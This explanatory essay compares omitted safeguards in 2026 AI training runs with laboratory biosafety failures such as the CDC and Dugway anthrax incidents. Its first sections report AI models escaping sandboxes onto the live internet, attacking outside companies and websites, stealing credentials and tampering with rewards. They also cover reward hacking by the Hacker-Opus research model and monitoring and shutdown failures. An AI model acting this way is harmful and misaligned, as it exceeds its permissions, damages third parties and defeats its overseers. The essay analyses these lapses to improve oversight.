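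Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by Claude, which kept writing that the internet it saw was a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic partly withdrew this description because Claude had explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real, which the company considered reckless. Both accounts can be right, since Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened on a closed network, and the models also differed in what they did on an open one. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the worst incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The harm from omitting a safeguard can therefore differ sharply between models, so a clean record with earlier models is weak evidence about how the next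 one will behave.

The discovery led Anthropic to pause higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

### An alarm without a stop

On September 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model gained access to the live internet while training on an information-search task for which it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timeline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

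OpenAI detected the problem and a person responded within 18 minutes, but stopping the run then took more than eight times as long. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI admitted that its safety case, its structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The second assumption was correct, but detection was of limited use without a working way to stop the run.

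The person who acknowledged the alert may have believed that the shutdown would handle the rest. This would fit Rasmussen's point about redundant defences, in which each person relies on a layer they can't see. But this is a guess, and a confusing alert or uncertainty about who had the authority to stop the run would explain the delay equally well.

This was a second failure, after OpenAI had tried to fix the first. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and in August OpenAI responded by pausing RL for two weeks and tightening security. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that those upgrades were insufficient. After the September run, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated a fix and tested the system further. It abandoned the affected run and planned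 to retrain the model from scratch.

### Which lapses lasted longest

The disclosed cases fit fairly well with the expectation that omissions last longest when they cause no visible trouble:

| Lapse | What could have revealed it | Time before the company noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access during OpenAI's September run | A monitor built for the purpose | Under 15 minutes |
| Reward hacking by Mythos Preview | Strange notes in the model's work | About three days of training |
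| Anthropic's tests with an open connection | Transcripts that nobody had read closely | About seven months, for the earliest known incident |
| OpenAI's graders reading the chain of thought | A scan of old training runs | Until OpenAI built the scanner |
| Anthropic's larger chain-of-thought error | An inspection of what the reward code received | The training of three models |

The network failures are useful to compare because both companies had nearly the same safeguard. OpenAI noticed its failure within minutes because it was monitoring the run. Anthropic found its open connection only after another company's report of a problem prompted it to search. OpenAI is not necessarily quicker in general, since its graders read the chain of thought until the company scanned for that problem. The table omits lapses that nobody has found yet, which may have lasted longer than any listed.

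### Training on flawed environments deliberately

Anthropic tested what happens if a company lets bad environments into training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Opus with large-scale RL on 80 real production environments. Each environment either had a record of reward hacking during at least one actual training run or had failed a quality review because a model could cheat in it. The researchers then tested the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, in simulated incidents, where another language model faked the responses to its commands so that nothing real was at risk.

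Hacker-Opus learned to cheat on its training tasks and also did much worse things in new situations. It broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked simulated outside companies to get an answer key, sometimes after describing the target as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons if a grader would score it well. The checkpoint the researchers started from never carried out an unauthorised attack in these tests.

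In tests without an obvious grader, or without a chance to earn reward by misbehaving, Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved. The researchers found no sign that it aimed to preserve itself or sabotage research. They warn that it would be hard to identify as misaligned with ordinary alignment tests. A careful release decision based on those tests might therefore not make up for careless training.

The experiment gives little indication of how much damage one lapse would do. Hacker-Opus was trained on environments chosen for their flaws, whereas somewhat over 10% of the environments in Anthropic's real mix in April had faults, and not all of those faults involved cheating. The researchers regard their setup as a plausible stand-in for a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking, which differs from the case of a company whose review misses a few bad environments. They have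 not established how the damage grows between these two cases. A small share of cheating might have almost no effect, or a model might learn the general lesson from surprisingly few examples.

The comparison with the starting checkpoint also can't separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of more RL. Anthropic's released models are a rough control, since they also went through extensive RL and misbehaved less in the same simulations. But they differ from Hacker-Opus in other ways, including their alignment training.

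Anthropic suspects that imperfect environments contributed to the July incidents, and credits its spring clean-up with preventing worse ones. The second claim is convenient for the company, and the experiment supports it only indirectly. Anthropic later searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident. It found no single root cause, and the behaviour had not become more common as RL runs progressed. The experiment makes a link between flawed environments and reckless hacking plausible, but doesn't show that this link explains the real incidents.

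### Redwood's charge of inadequate processes

Redwood Research argues that the repeated exposures at Anthropic prove its development processes were inadequate, and that the company should have reworked its process after the first technical error with Opus 4.6 so that the same thing could not happen again. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work, and that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken one person about two weeks to set up.

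The arithmetic supports the first estimate. Redwood proposes reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes expose the chain of thought, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 1 − 0.92^100, which is over 99.9%. The smaller error affected only 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had about a 1% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would have required about 30,000 samples. Anthropic can reasonably say that the smaller error was hard to find, but the larger one should have been easy to find for anyone who knew what to look for, though Redwood adds that miscommunication about the goal may have contributed.

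Redwood concedes that Anthropic was not relying much on the chain of thought in its claims about risk, so keeping it readable was not a top priority. Redwood also thinks the company takes more care with the central parts of its safety plan. The July disclosures, which came later, weaken this defence. Keeping a model off the internet while it practises hacking is clearly a central precaution, and Anthropic had left it to one setting in a partner's environment.

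Anthropic mostly agrees with Redwood's criticism in its own account, which describes tangled code, a strained review system and human reviewers who dismissed valid warnings. The two accounts differ on how much needed fixing. Redwood was guessing from outside and considering only one error, while Anthropic found enough problems to stop changing its environments for a month. Two weeks of work might have protected Mythos Preview's chain of thought, but it would not have fixed the other faults in those environments.

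OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can expose the chain of thought to its graders even when it is trying not to. In its article on Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its graders from seeing the chain of thought, and said it had heard that people there put a lot of effort into this. OpenAI then disclosed that some of its graders had been reading it. The two companies have different code and priorities, but both made the same kind of mistake and released models affected by it. On this evidence, Anthropic's processes were inadequate in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's were inadequate to a lesser degree.

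Redwood worries more about future mistakes than about those made so far. Current models are probably not capable enough for such mistakes to be catastrophic, and the main damage so far is that researchers have less reason to trust what the models write. But companies are handing more of their development work to AI systems, and Redwood expects these systems to concentrate on whatever somebody might check and to overlook hard-to-notice errors like these. A company would then be making more changes with less human attention to each.

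### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

Everything above depends on companies choosing to publish, and they don't always. On September 5, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, and it promised rules for future disclosures. The day before, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective had reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Later that month, TechSpot reported that one of OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September.

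The detailed accounts come from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not show that other companies have fewer lapses. OpenAI found its grading error because it had built a tool to detect it, and a company without such a tool would have had nothing to report. Both companies also invited outsiders to examine their mistakes, which made them better known.

The published percentages are hard to compare with one another, and none of them gives the share of runs on which a safeguard failed. Anthropic counts affected episodes in its April risk report. In an August post it counts environments, but says only that "a fraction of runs" had trained on the chain of thought. OpenAI's 1.5% refers to attempts by one model. An exposure in 8% of episodes might come from one line of shared code that nobody touched for months or from separate mistakes by a dozen teams, which would require different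 remedies.

The disclosures also lack a count of the runs that went right. A company that reports five failures has an omission rate of at least 1% if it launched 500 runs, but the rate could be as low as 0.01% if it launched 50,000. Readers cannot tell from these reports whether safeguards eroded over time, as the theories of drift predict, because that would require a monthly record of omissions. The cluster of disclosures in 2026 could mean that the companies' practices got worse as they trained more models, or that the companies had started looking for failures.

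## Laboratory-acquired infections and failed inactivation

Biologists have recorded laboratory-acquired infections since the 1880s, so they have a far longer history of failures to study than AI companies do. Workers in a microbiology laboratory repeat the same few precautions all day, and usually nothing visible happens when someone skips one. The infection records show which failures made people ill and how investigators explained them, but not how often workers skip a precaution.

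Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely harm healthy people, and level 2 is for those such as *Salmonella* that cause moderate, usually treatable disease. Level 3 is for pathogens such as the tuberculosis bacterium, which can spread through the air and kill, so staff handle open cultures inside ventilated cabinets in a room that draws air inwards. Level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola virus, and workers wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets. Some of these protections are built into the laboratory and run continuously, but others, such as putting on gloves or moving a culture into the cabinet, require someone to act every time.

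### Infections without a recognised accident

In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike analysed 3,921 laboratory-acquired infections from surveys and published reports. He could connect fewer than one in five with a recognised accident, such as a needle prick or a spill. For most of the others, people knew only that the infected person had worked with or near the pathogen. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) lists the five most common diseases in Pike's collection as brucellosis, Q fever, typhoid, viral hepatitis and tuberculosis.

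Aerosols, clouds of particles small enough to float in the air, could explain many of the unexplained cases, since ordinary tasks such as pipetting can produce them unnoticed. *Virology laboratory biohazards* cites a review in which 101 of 125 aerosol-related infections followed routine procedures rather than a distinct accident. This figure and Pike's share a weakness, because infections from small spills that workers missed or were embarrassed to mention are counted as cases with no accident.

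According to *Laboratory Exposures to Brucellae and Implications for Bioterrorism*, accidents such as broken tubes cause only about 20% of laboratory infections with *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis. More often, people had sniffed culture plates, worked with live bacteria on an open bench, or gone without gloves and masks. Someone can repeat these unsafe habits for years before falling ill.

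But some people became infected with no apparent breach of procedure. In one case, a technician caught meningococcal disease while following the laboratory's protocol, so stricter compliance would not have prevented the infection. The protocol allowed staff to do the work on an open bench with glass pipettes. The laboratory then moved the task into a safety cabinet, replaced the glass pipettes with cotton swabs and offered staff a vaccine.

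### How many infections come from broken procedures

The most quoted modern figures come from Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They searched journals, infection databases and the media and found 94 usable reports covering 309 infected people, eight of whom died. They attributed 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors, 7.4% to needlesticks and 7.1% to spills.

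The reviewers defined procedural error very broadly, to cover both identified and suspected breaches of procedure, with examples including inadequate training and the wrong protective equipment. One type of *Salmonella* also infected 154 of the 309 people, and the reviewers classed 150 of those cases as procedural errors. Without it, the share of infections classed as procedural errors falls to about 64 of 155, or 41%.

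Most of those *Salmonella* cases (109) belonged to a single US outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. The investigation also looked at teaching laboratories where nobody fell ill. Their facilities and safety policies were essentially the same as those in affected teaching laboratories, but their students were more familiar with biosafety training and with the symptoms of infection. The difference in training might therefore explain who got sick, which the written rules don't, although students in the unaffected laboratories may also have had better teachers in other respects.

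Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections*, reached a much lower figure. They analysed 234 studies from 1974 to 2024, counted incidents instead of infected people, and separated accidents from procedural errors. Procedural errors caused 38.3% of the bacterial incidents and 18.0% of the viral ones, or about 31% of the two combined. Roughly a third of the incidents had no stated cause in the original reports.

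Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the search to 2024 and found 712 human cases in 250 reports. Research laboratories had 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories, which test patients' samples, had 227 infections and five deaths. Needlesticks and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment were major risks in both. Inadequate decontamination was also common in research laboratories, and improper sample handling was more common in clinical ones. We can't tell from these totals which type of laboratory is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many people worked in each or how often they handled pathogens. Dhawan and colleagues also caution that most causes are unknown or under-reported.

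Departures from procedure are clearly a common cause of laboratory infections, but these reviews don't establish precisely what share they cause. Estimates vary from about 70% to about 30%, depending on whether the reviewers count people or incidents and on what they define as an error.

### Canada's mandatory reports

Canada has better data because, since December 2015, its licensed laboratories have had to report exposures to dangerous pathogens even when nobody becomes ill. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 361 confirmed exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022, affecting 781 people. Procedural problems and sharp objects were the most common types of incident, at 23% of citations each.

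Laboratories also have to report why an incident happened, and they can name several root causes. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of 71 incidents involved human factors, which include both deliberate corner-cutting and honest slips. Standard operating procedures were involved in 38%, and some incidents fell into both groups. The second group includes procedures that staff didn't follow, procedures that staff followed but that were wrong for the task, and procedures that should have existed but didn't. These problems need different solutions, but the published totals don't separate them.

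The trend over time is also hard to interpret. The share of root causes that laboratories attributed to standard operating procedures fell from 34% in 2016 to 23% in 2022, while the share attributed to human factors rose from 9% to 24%. Balbontin and colleagues suggest that investigations may have led laboratories to improve their documents. But specific examples of human factors were added to the reporting form in March 2018, and between 2017 and 2018 the share for procedures fell from 36% to 22% while the share for human factors rose from 13% to 22%. After that, the share for procedures varied between 19% and 25% without a clear trend. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from laboratories classifying the same kinds of events differently. An AI company that changes its incident form could misread its own trend in the same way.

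Laboratory exposure seldom leads to illness. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) report in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* that 36 of 1,058 affected people (3.4%) developed a suspected or confirmed infection from 2016 to 2024. Most exposed workers therefore see no ill effects, and according to theories of drift, this kind of feedback erodes precautions.

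The infected people were less likely than the uninfected to have been in an incident involving a known procedural problem, and more likely to have been in one of unknown type. This doesn't mean that breaking procedure is safe, because people who notice a breach report it and can get preventive treatment. Within a week, 30% of the uninfected people had received such treatment, compared with 11% of the infected. The data also include many noticed breaches that did no harm, whereas an exposure that nobody notices is recorded only if the person later falls ill.

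Of the 362 incidents from 2016 to 2023 with known causes, eight led to confirmed infections. The odds of infection were about 4.5 times as high when protective equipment had failed or was inadequate, but with only eight infections, the true ratio could plausibly be from just above 1 to 19. Half of the infections happened despite adequate equipment. Procedural problems showed no significant association with infection, although one could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

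### The anthrax exposure at CDC in 2014

Laboratories often kill a pathogen so that people can study its remains with fewer precautions. This step, called inactivation, resembles a per-run safeguard because everyone who later handles the material relies on it but can't see whether it worked.

On June 5, 2014, a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria at biosafety level 3. According to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, the scientist wanted to analyse the extracts by mass spectrometry, which can identify bacterial species quickly. One of the eight was *Bacillus anthracis*, which causes anthrax and can form spores, dormant cells that are very hard to kill. The extraction chemicals, formic acid and acetonitrile, were also supposed to kill the bacteria.

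The laboratory treated the extracts for 24 hours and sent them to colleagues working at level 2. It also kept a sterility plate, a dish on which any surviving bacteria would grow, but the material on it had been treated for only ten minutes. On June 13, eight days after the preparation, a scientist noticed growth on the anthrax plate. As CDC later testified, this did not prove that the extracts were live, because they had been treated for much longer, but the agency could no longer rule it out. It began tracing everyone who might have had contact with the extracts and offered them preventive treatment.

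ISHN's *CDC director releases after action report on recent anthrax incident* describes later tests at CDC and Michigan's health department, in which the chemicals killed all ordinary anthrax cells within ten minutes. In CDC's tests on spores, however, a very small number survived even after 24 hours, so full treatment did not reliably make the extracts safe. Blacksell and colleagues list no infections from the incident.

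CDC's explanation changed. At first, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*, the agency emphasised that the laboratory had not used validated procedures, and promised refresher training and disciplinary action as needed. In its full report (CDC, 2014), the agency confirmed that the laboratory had used unapproved sterilisation techniques and transferred material without confirming that it was inactive. But it also found that the laboratory had no standard procedure covering inactivation and transfer for all its work with such pathogens, that staff did not know the published research well enough, and that they had used a disease-causing strain when a harmless one would have worked.

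A refresher course could not have taught the right procedure, because none existed. A checklist might not have helped much either, since the scientist could have honestly ticked a box saying the samples had been through inactivation. A rule that held every sample until a proper sterility test came back clean would have had a better chance, because the plate did eventually reveal the problem, though only after the extracts had left.

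### Twelve years of live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, sent out live anthrax for much longer. In *Shipment of Inactivated Bacillus anthracis (Anthrax)*, Hassell (2015) told a congressional subcommittee that the Defense Department relied on dead anthrax to develop protection against biological threats. The Washington Times (2015) reported that military laboratories used gamma radiation to kill the spores, then cultured samples to look for survivors. Other laboratories used the treated spores to calibrate detectors, among other things.

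On May 22, 2015, a commercial laboratory in Maryland told the Pentagon that it had tested a shipment and found live anthrax spores, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*. The Defense Department then tested the stock at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground and found live anthrax in 17 of 33 batches, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD’s Live Anthrax Incident ‘Will Never Happen Again’* (2015). GAO, the US government's audit office, put the total at 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. A U.S. Army investigation traced them to all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

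Defense One's *You’re Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) quotes the Pentagon's review as finding that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly". But the protocols were deficient. Inside Defense lists weaknesses in their methods for setting the radiation dose, testing for surviving spores and preventing contamination. According to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, the reviewers considered the failure to detect live spores after irradiation the crucial misstep.

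Any test of a small sample can repeatedly miss live spores when few survive. Suppose, for illustration, that ten live spores remain in a batch and a technician cultures a randomly chosen 5% of it. Even if every live spore in the sample grows, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so the batch would pass about 60% of the time. Each pass would have strengthened confidence in the radiation dose, much as each safe shuttle flight strengthened NASA's confidence in its booster joints.

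The Army's own investigation was harder on Dugway's management. Investigators called the shipments a serious breach of regulations and accused a former leader of minimising earlier incidents that should have prompted improvements. But they lacked the evidence to identify a single point of failure. According to Federal News Network, they did not conclusively connect the management lapses to the live shipments, and they pointed to wider ignorance among scientists about how to kill spores reliably. The findings of the two investigations are compatible, because staff can follow a laboratory's instructions exactly and still ship something that regulations prohibit, and better managers might have questioned those instructions sooner.

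Blacksell and colleagues classify both the CDC incident and Dugway as "procedural error". They cite the military shipments as showing the need to adhere to laboratory procedures, but if the Pentagon's finding is right, Dugway's staff followed the procedures for years without preventing the shipments.

### Skipped steps and steps that don't work

The difference matters because a remedy for skipped steps can leave an ineffective step untouched. In several well-documented cases, staff carried out the precaution and it failed anyway:

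| Case | What staff did | Why the precaution failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Brucella* infections from sniffing plates | Departed from safe practice | Nobody applied it |
| CDC, 2014 | Treated the samples but didn't confirm that they were sterile | The chemicals did not reliably kill spores, and no standard procedure covered the work |
| Dugway, 2004–2015 | Apparently followed the written protocol | The protocol was inadequate for both killing spores and detecting survivors |
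| US typhus infections, 1954 | Ran contaminated glassware through steam sterilisers | The sterilisers were faulty, although their gauges looked normal |
| Vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Used disinfectant that had expired | Bacteria escaped into the air |

*Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* describes the 1954 case, in which six support staff caught typhus. An inspector reading the gauges would have found nothing wrong. The Lanzhou plant had the worst outcome, with 10,528 brucellosis infections. The plant could have recorded every disinfection as complete, because only the disinfectant's expiry date showed whether the treatment would work.

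The earlier calculation covered only omissions, so another term must be added for such cases. Let p again be the omission rate, and let f be the probability that the safeguard fails even when someone applies it as written. The unprotected share is then p + (1 − p)f. If p is 0.1% and f is 1%, about 55 of 5,000 runs go unprotected, and only five of them involve an omission. A company with perfect compliance would still have 50 unprotected runs. At Dugway, where about half the batches in stock were live, stricter compliance would have made almost no difference.

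AI companies have had failures of both types. Anthropic's larger chain-of-thought error was in shared code, so a researcher could have followed the launch procedure and still exposed the model's reasoning to the reward. OpenAI's automatic shutdown didn't stop the run in September 2026. A record that somebody applied the safeguard would not have revealed either problem. Testing the result would be more likely to reveal them, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside the run, or by changing the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes. As the Dugway case shows, these tests also need to be sensitive enough to detect a rare failure.

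### Mouth pipettes and safety cabinets

Laboratory workers used to measure liquids by mouth pipetting, which meant sucking them into a glass tube as if through a straw. Blacksell and colleagues recount an early survey of 50 laboratory typhoid infections going back to 1885. Of the 23 cases with a known route of infection, 16 came from mouth pipetting. Telling people to be careful was never going to be very reliable when a moment's inattention could put bacteria in their mouths. Rubber bulbs and mechanical pipettes let them draw up liquids without using their mouths.

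The later figures suggest, though not strongly, that the danger declined. Phillips and Bailey, in *Hazards of Mouth Pipetting*, cite surveys that attributed 34 of 1,342 infections to mouth pipetting between 1930 and 1950, and 10 of 641 between 1951 and 1963. The fall from 2.5% to 1.6% is small enough to be chance. In the Canadian data for 2016 to 2024, ingestion accounts for only 12 of 1,058 exposed people, but seven of those 12 became infected. Ingestion is evidently still dangerous but has become rare, as one would expect if the change in equipment worked. However, the Canadian figures come from a different country and reporting system, so they can't be used to measure the size of the effect.

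A typical safety cabinet protects against airborne infection by drawing air away from the worker and filtering it, so that droplets from a culture don't reach anyone's lungs. *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* dates the cabinet's development to 1958 and describes it as a pivotal advance. But staff don't always use one. In Canada in 2024, exposures often happened when staff opened or examined cultures on an ordinary bench without knowing that the cultures contained a higher-risk pathogen. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that using a cabinet for such tasks may not be common practice.

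A mechanical pipette is about as convenient as mouth pipetting, so a worker in a hurry has little reason to go back to the dangerous method. With a biosafety cabinet, workers can still use the open bench, which is often easier, and somebody has to decide for each culture whether the cabinet is necessary. A secure environment for training will have the same weakness if researchers can also launch runs outside it and must judge for themselves which runs are risky.

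It is uncertain how much these changes reduced infections overall, because the diseases themselves became rarer. The National Research Council points out that reported human cases of brucellosis in the United States fell from more than 6,000 in 1947 to 407 in 1963, one of which was specifically identified as laboratory-associated. Reported tuberculosis cases fell from 121,000 in 1950 to 22,500 in 1984. Laboratories therefore received fewer dangerous samples, and infections among their staff would probably have declined even without better equipment. Hepatitis B became more common in the population over part of the same period and became the leading laboratory infection.

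Rates per worker avoid one of these problems. In British clinical laboratories, infections fell by about three-quarters, from 62.7 per 100,000 person-years in 1988–89 to 16.2 in 1994–95, but pathogens, vaccines and working practices may all have changed over that period. The physical case for both devices is strong, because workers can't swallow material that is kept out of their mouths. The historical statistics are consistent with that case but would not establish it alone.

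It is similarly unclear how much stricter biosafety levels reduce infections. In the review by Blacksell and colleagues, 81.2% of infections came from pathogens in risk group 2, which laboratories usually handle at level 2, and 1.0% came from risk group 4, the most dangerous group. Better containment may explain some of the difference, but far fewer people work with the most dangerous pathogens. In Canada in 2024, 975 of 1,052 licences were for risk group 2 and two were for risk group 4.

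### Counting runs and counting infections

Nobody can calculate an omission rate from the infection records, because they don't include how many times workers did the task correctly. In 1989 the National Research Council estimated that perhaps 500,000 Americans worked with infectious material, thought this was probably too low, and had no figures for how often they handled each pathogen. Even Canada calculates its incident rate per licence, although one licence may cover a handful of people and another a large hospital laboratory. US data on the most tightly regulated pathogens allow a rough estimate of infections per researcher. About 10,000 researchers had access to these pathogens between 2004 and 2010, and eight caught infections. If the number of researchers was steady, the rate was about one infection per 9,000 researcher-years, but this doesn't measure how many precautions they skipped.

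Laboratory-acquired infections are undercounted by an unknown amount. Workers may not report them for fear of blame, and doctors can't always tell whether someone was infected in the laboratory or at home. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that existing catalogues are incomplete partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting. Countries that disclose more will also look worse. Voluntary disclosures by AI companies have the same problems, but a company has a large advantage over a biology laboratory because its cluster can log every run and keep the configuration. The company can then count both the failures and the runs that went right, and check years later for things nobody thought to check at the time.

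Pathogens are more stable than models. An anthrax spore that survives 24 hours in formic acid this year will survive it next year, so CDC could repeat the treatment and find out what had probably happened. Once a laboratory has shown that a radiation dose kills a given preparation of spores, the result holds as long as the preparation and the equipment stay the same. A model's behaviour changes during training and, unlike a spore, a model may look for gaps in the procedure. Its successor may be better at finding them, so a sandbox that held last year's model needs a new test with this year's, even if the sandbox's code hasn't changed.

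## What inspections and audits detect

Infection records include only cases where someone was harmed or noticed an exposure. Inspectors can find a skipped precaution before it hurts anyone, but they see only a small part of a laboratory's work, usually while the staff know they are being watched. Audits of AI training have the same two limits.

### The Select Agent Program

Congress first ordered controls on dangerous pathogens in 1996, after someone in the United States obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and extended them after the 2001 anthrax attacks, according to GAO. CDC and the Department of Agriculture enforce them through the Federal Select Agent Program. "Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered institutions, and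 8,902 people had permission to work with select agents.

An institution typically has to renew its registration every three years, and inspectors then review all its registered laboratories and documents. The program's policy is to make at least one shorter visit between renewals to verify compliance, and it aims to inspect level 4 laboratories every year. One or two inspectors may spend a day at a simple laboratory, while up to ten may spend a couple of weeks at a complex one. Inspectors work through checklists, read safety plans and training records, examine the rooms and interview staff.

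The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Its figures on inspection reports imply about 169 in 2025, when a lapse in government funding limited its work for 43 days.

Inspectors nearly always find possible breaches of the regulations. *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 500 inspections of 275 institutions between 2013 and 2015. CDC's inspectors recorded 8,111 possible breaches, with at least two at every institution and a median of 22. Yet nearly three-quarters of the institutions reported no theft, loss or release of a select agent in those three years. CDC officials suspected under-reporting, and thought that an institution that reported no incidents for years might be riskier than one that reported some.

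The Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* gives later figures. From 2019 to 2023 inspectors recorded 3,447 departures from the regulations, of which 75% were of low severity and about 5% were serious. The program points out that serious departures fell from 6.7% of the total in 2019 to 3.6% in 2023. The years in between make this harder to interpret:

| Year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Serious share of departures |
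|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 189 | 48% | 6.7% |
| 2020 | 149 | 11% | 6.6% |
| 2021 | 206 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 2022 | 198 | 2% | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 198 | 41% | 3.6% |

The share of serious problems doubled between 2022 and 2023, as the program resumed unannounced visits after the pandemic. This fits earlier data. *Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections* (Bjork and Sosin, 2017) reports that in 2014 and 2015, 21% of the biosafety problems CDC inspectors found on unannounced visits were in the higher risk levels, compared with 12% on announced visits. For security problems, the figures were 18% and 7%. However, inspectors may have chosen riskier laboratories for unannounced visits. The share of serious problems was also high in 2020, when nearly all visits were announced, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. The figures don't establish whether the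 laboratories became safer.

### What inspectors check

Laboratories also have to inspect themselves every year. HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) compared these internal inspections with CDC's. Internal inspections should cover ten sets of regulatory requirements. On average, CDC found problems under five of them and the laboratories found problems under one. No laboratory found a problem under a set of requirements where CDC had found none. The sample was small and not random. About a third of the laboratories inspected themselves after CDC's visit, when they might already have fixed what CDC found, but most inspected themselves first and still missed problems that CDC later found.

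The annual self-inspection is itself a routine procedure, and three of the 21 laboratories had not done it as required. One missed a year because of holiday scheduling conflicts, and at another the responsible official had not understood the duty. None of the laboratories had paperwork showing that they had covered all ten sets of requirements.

CDC's inspectors also missed some problems. When GAO reviewed the program in 2017, many experts and laboratory representatives complained that inspectors spent too long counting vials and checking inventories. Some described inspectors checking whether a nickname such as "Rob" matched a registered "Robert". The experts doubted that counting vials did much to prevent theft, because a thief could take a little from a vial and grow more. Nobody had reported a theft since the reporting rule took effect in 2003, and the recent serious incidents had all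 been accidents. Officials replied that Congress had set up the program to deal with security, and that measuring whether staff work safely is much harder than checking that a door has a lock.

The program also did not verify that laboratories' procedures worked; it considered verification the laboratories' responsibility. Some of GAO's experts thought the program's lack of verification might have contributed to accidents such as the live anthrax shipments from Dugway, where staff had apparently followed a deficient protocol. In January 2017 the program's revised regulations added requirements for validating inactivation procedures.

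GAO has since closed all 11 recommendations in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) as implemented. The program now schedules inspections using risk scores based on an institution's size, the agents it holds and its past breaches. GAO had asked the program to identify the riskiest activities, but these scores are more useful for choosing which institution to visit than for choosing which task to watch.

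For AI companies, the equivalent of counting vials would be checking that every run has a completed launch form, which is quick but reveals little about whether the safeguards work.

### The suspension at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies some of the most dangerous pathogens. On July 18, 2019, the Federal Select Agent Program suspended USAMRIID's registration, according to Army Times (2019). The institute stopped its research on select agents, including the bacteria that cause plague and tularemia.

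Inspectors had found that the institute did not regularly recertify staff in its containment laboratories, that staff failed to follow local procedures, and that the wastewater decontamination system fell below standard. ABC7, a television station that obtained CDC's documents, reported that CDC labelled some violations serious and that several involved infected primates. The institute knew about at least one inspection that year in advance. Emails released by CDC show it discussing the schedule for a visit planned for March 18–29.

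The U.S. Army attributes many of the problems to the failure of Fort Detrick's steam sterilisation plant, which forced the institute to treat its wastewater with a new chemical system. Army Times dates the incident at the plant to May 2018, 14 months before the suspension. The plant's failure could easily explain the wastewater violations, and perhaps some of the cases where staff didn't follow procedures, if they were still adjusting to the new system, but it explains the missing recertification less well.

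The Army also maintains that employees, the public and the environment were never at risk, and that nobody detected pathogens outside the containment areas. But the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* reserves suspension for departures that pose an imminent danger to safety or to the pathogens' security. The program evidently took the violations more seriously than the Army did.

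In November 2019 CDC partly lifted the suspension. For a time, Army leaders and CDC reviewed and approved each set of studies before it began. This was much closer to a per-run safeguard than a visit every year or two, but it would be hard to do for thousands of training experiments.

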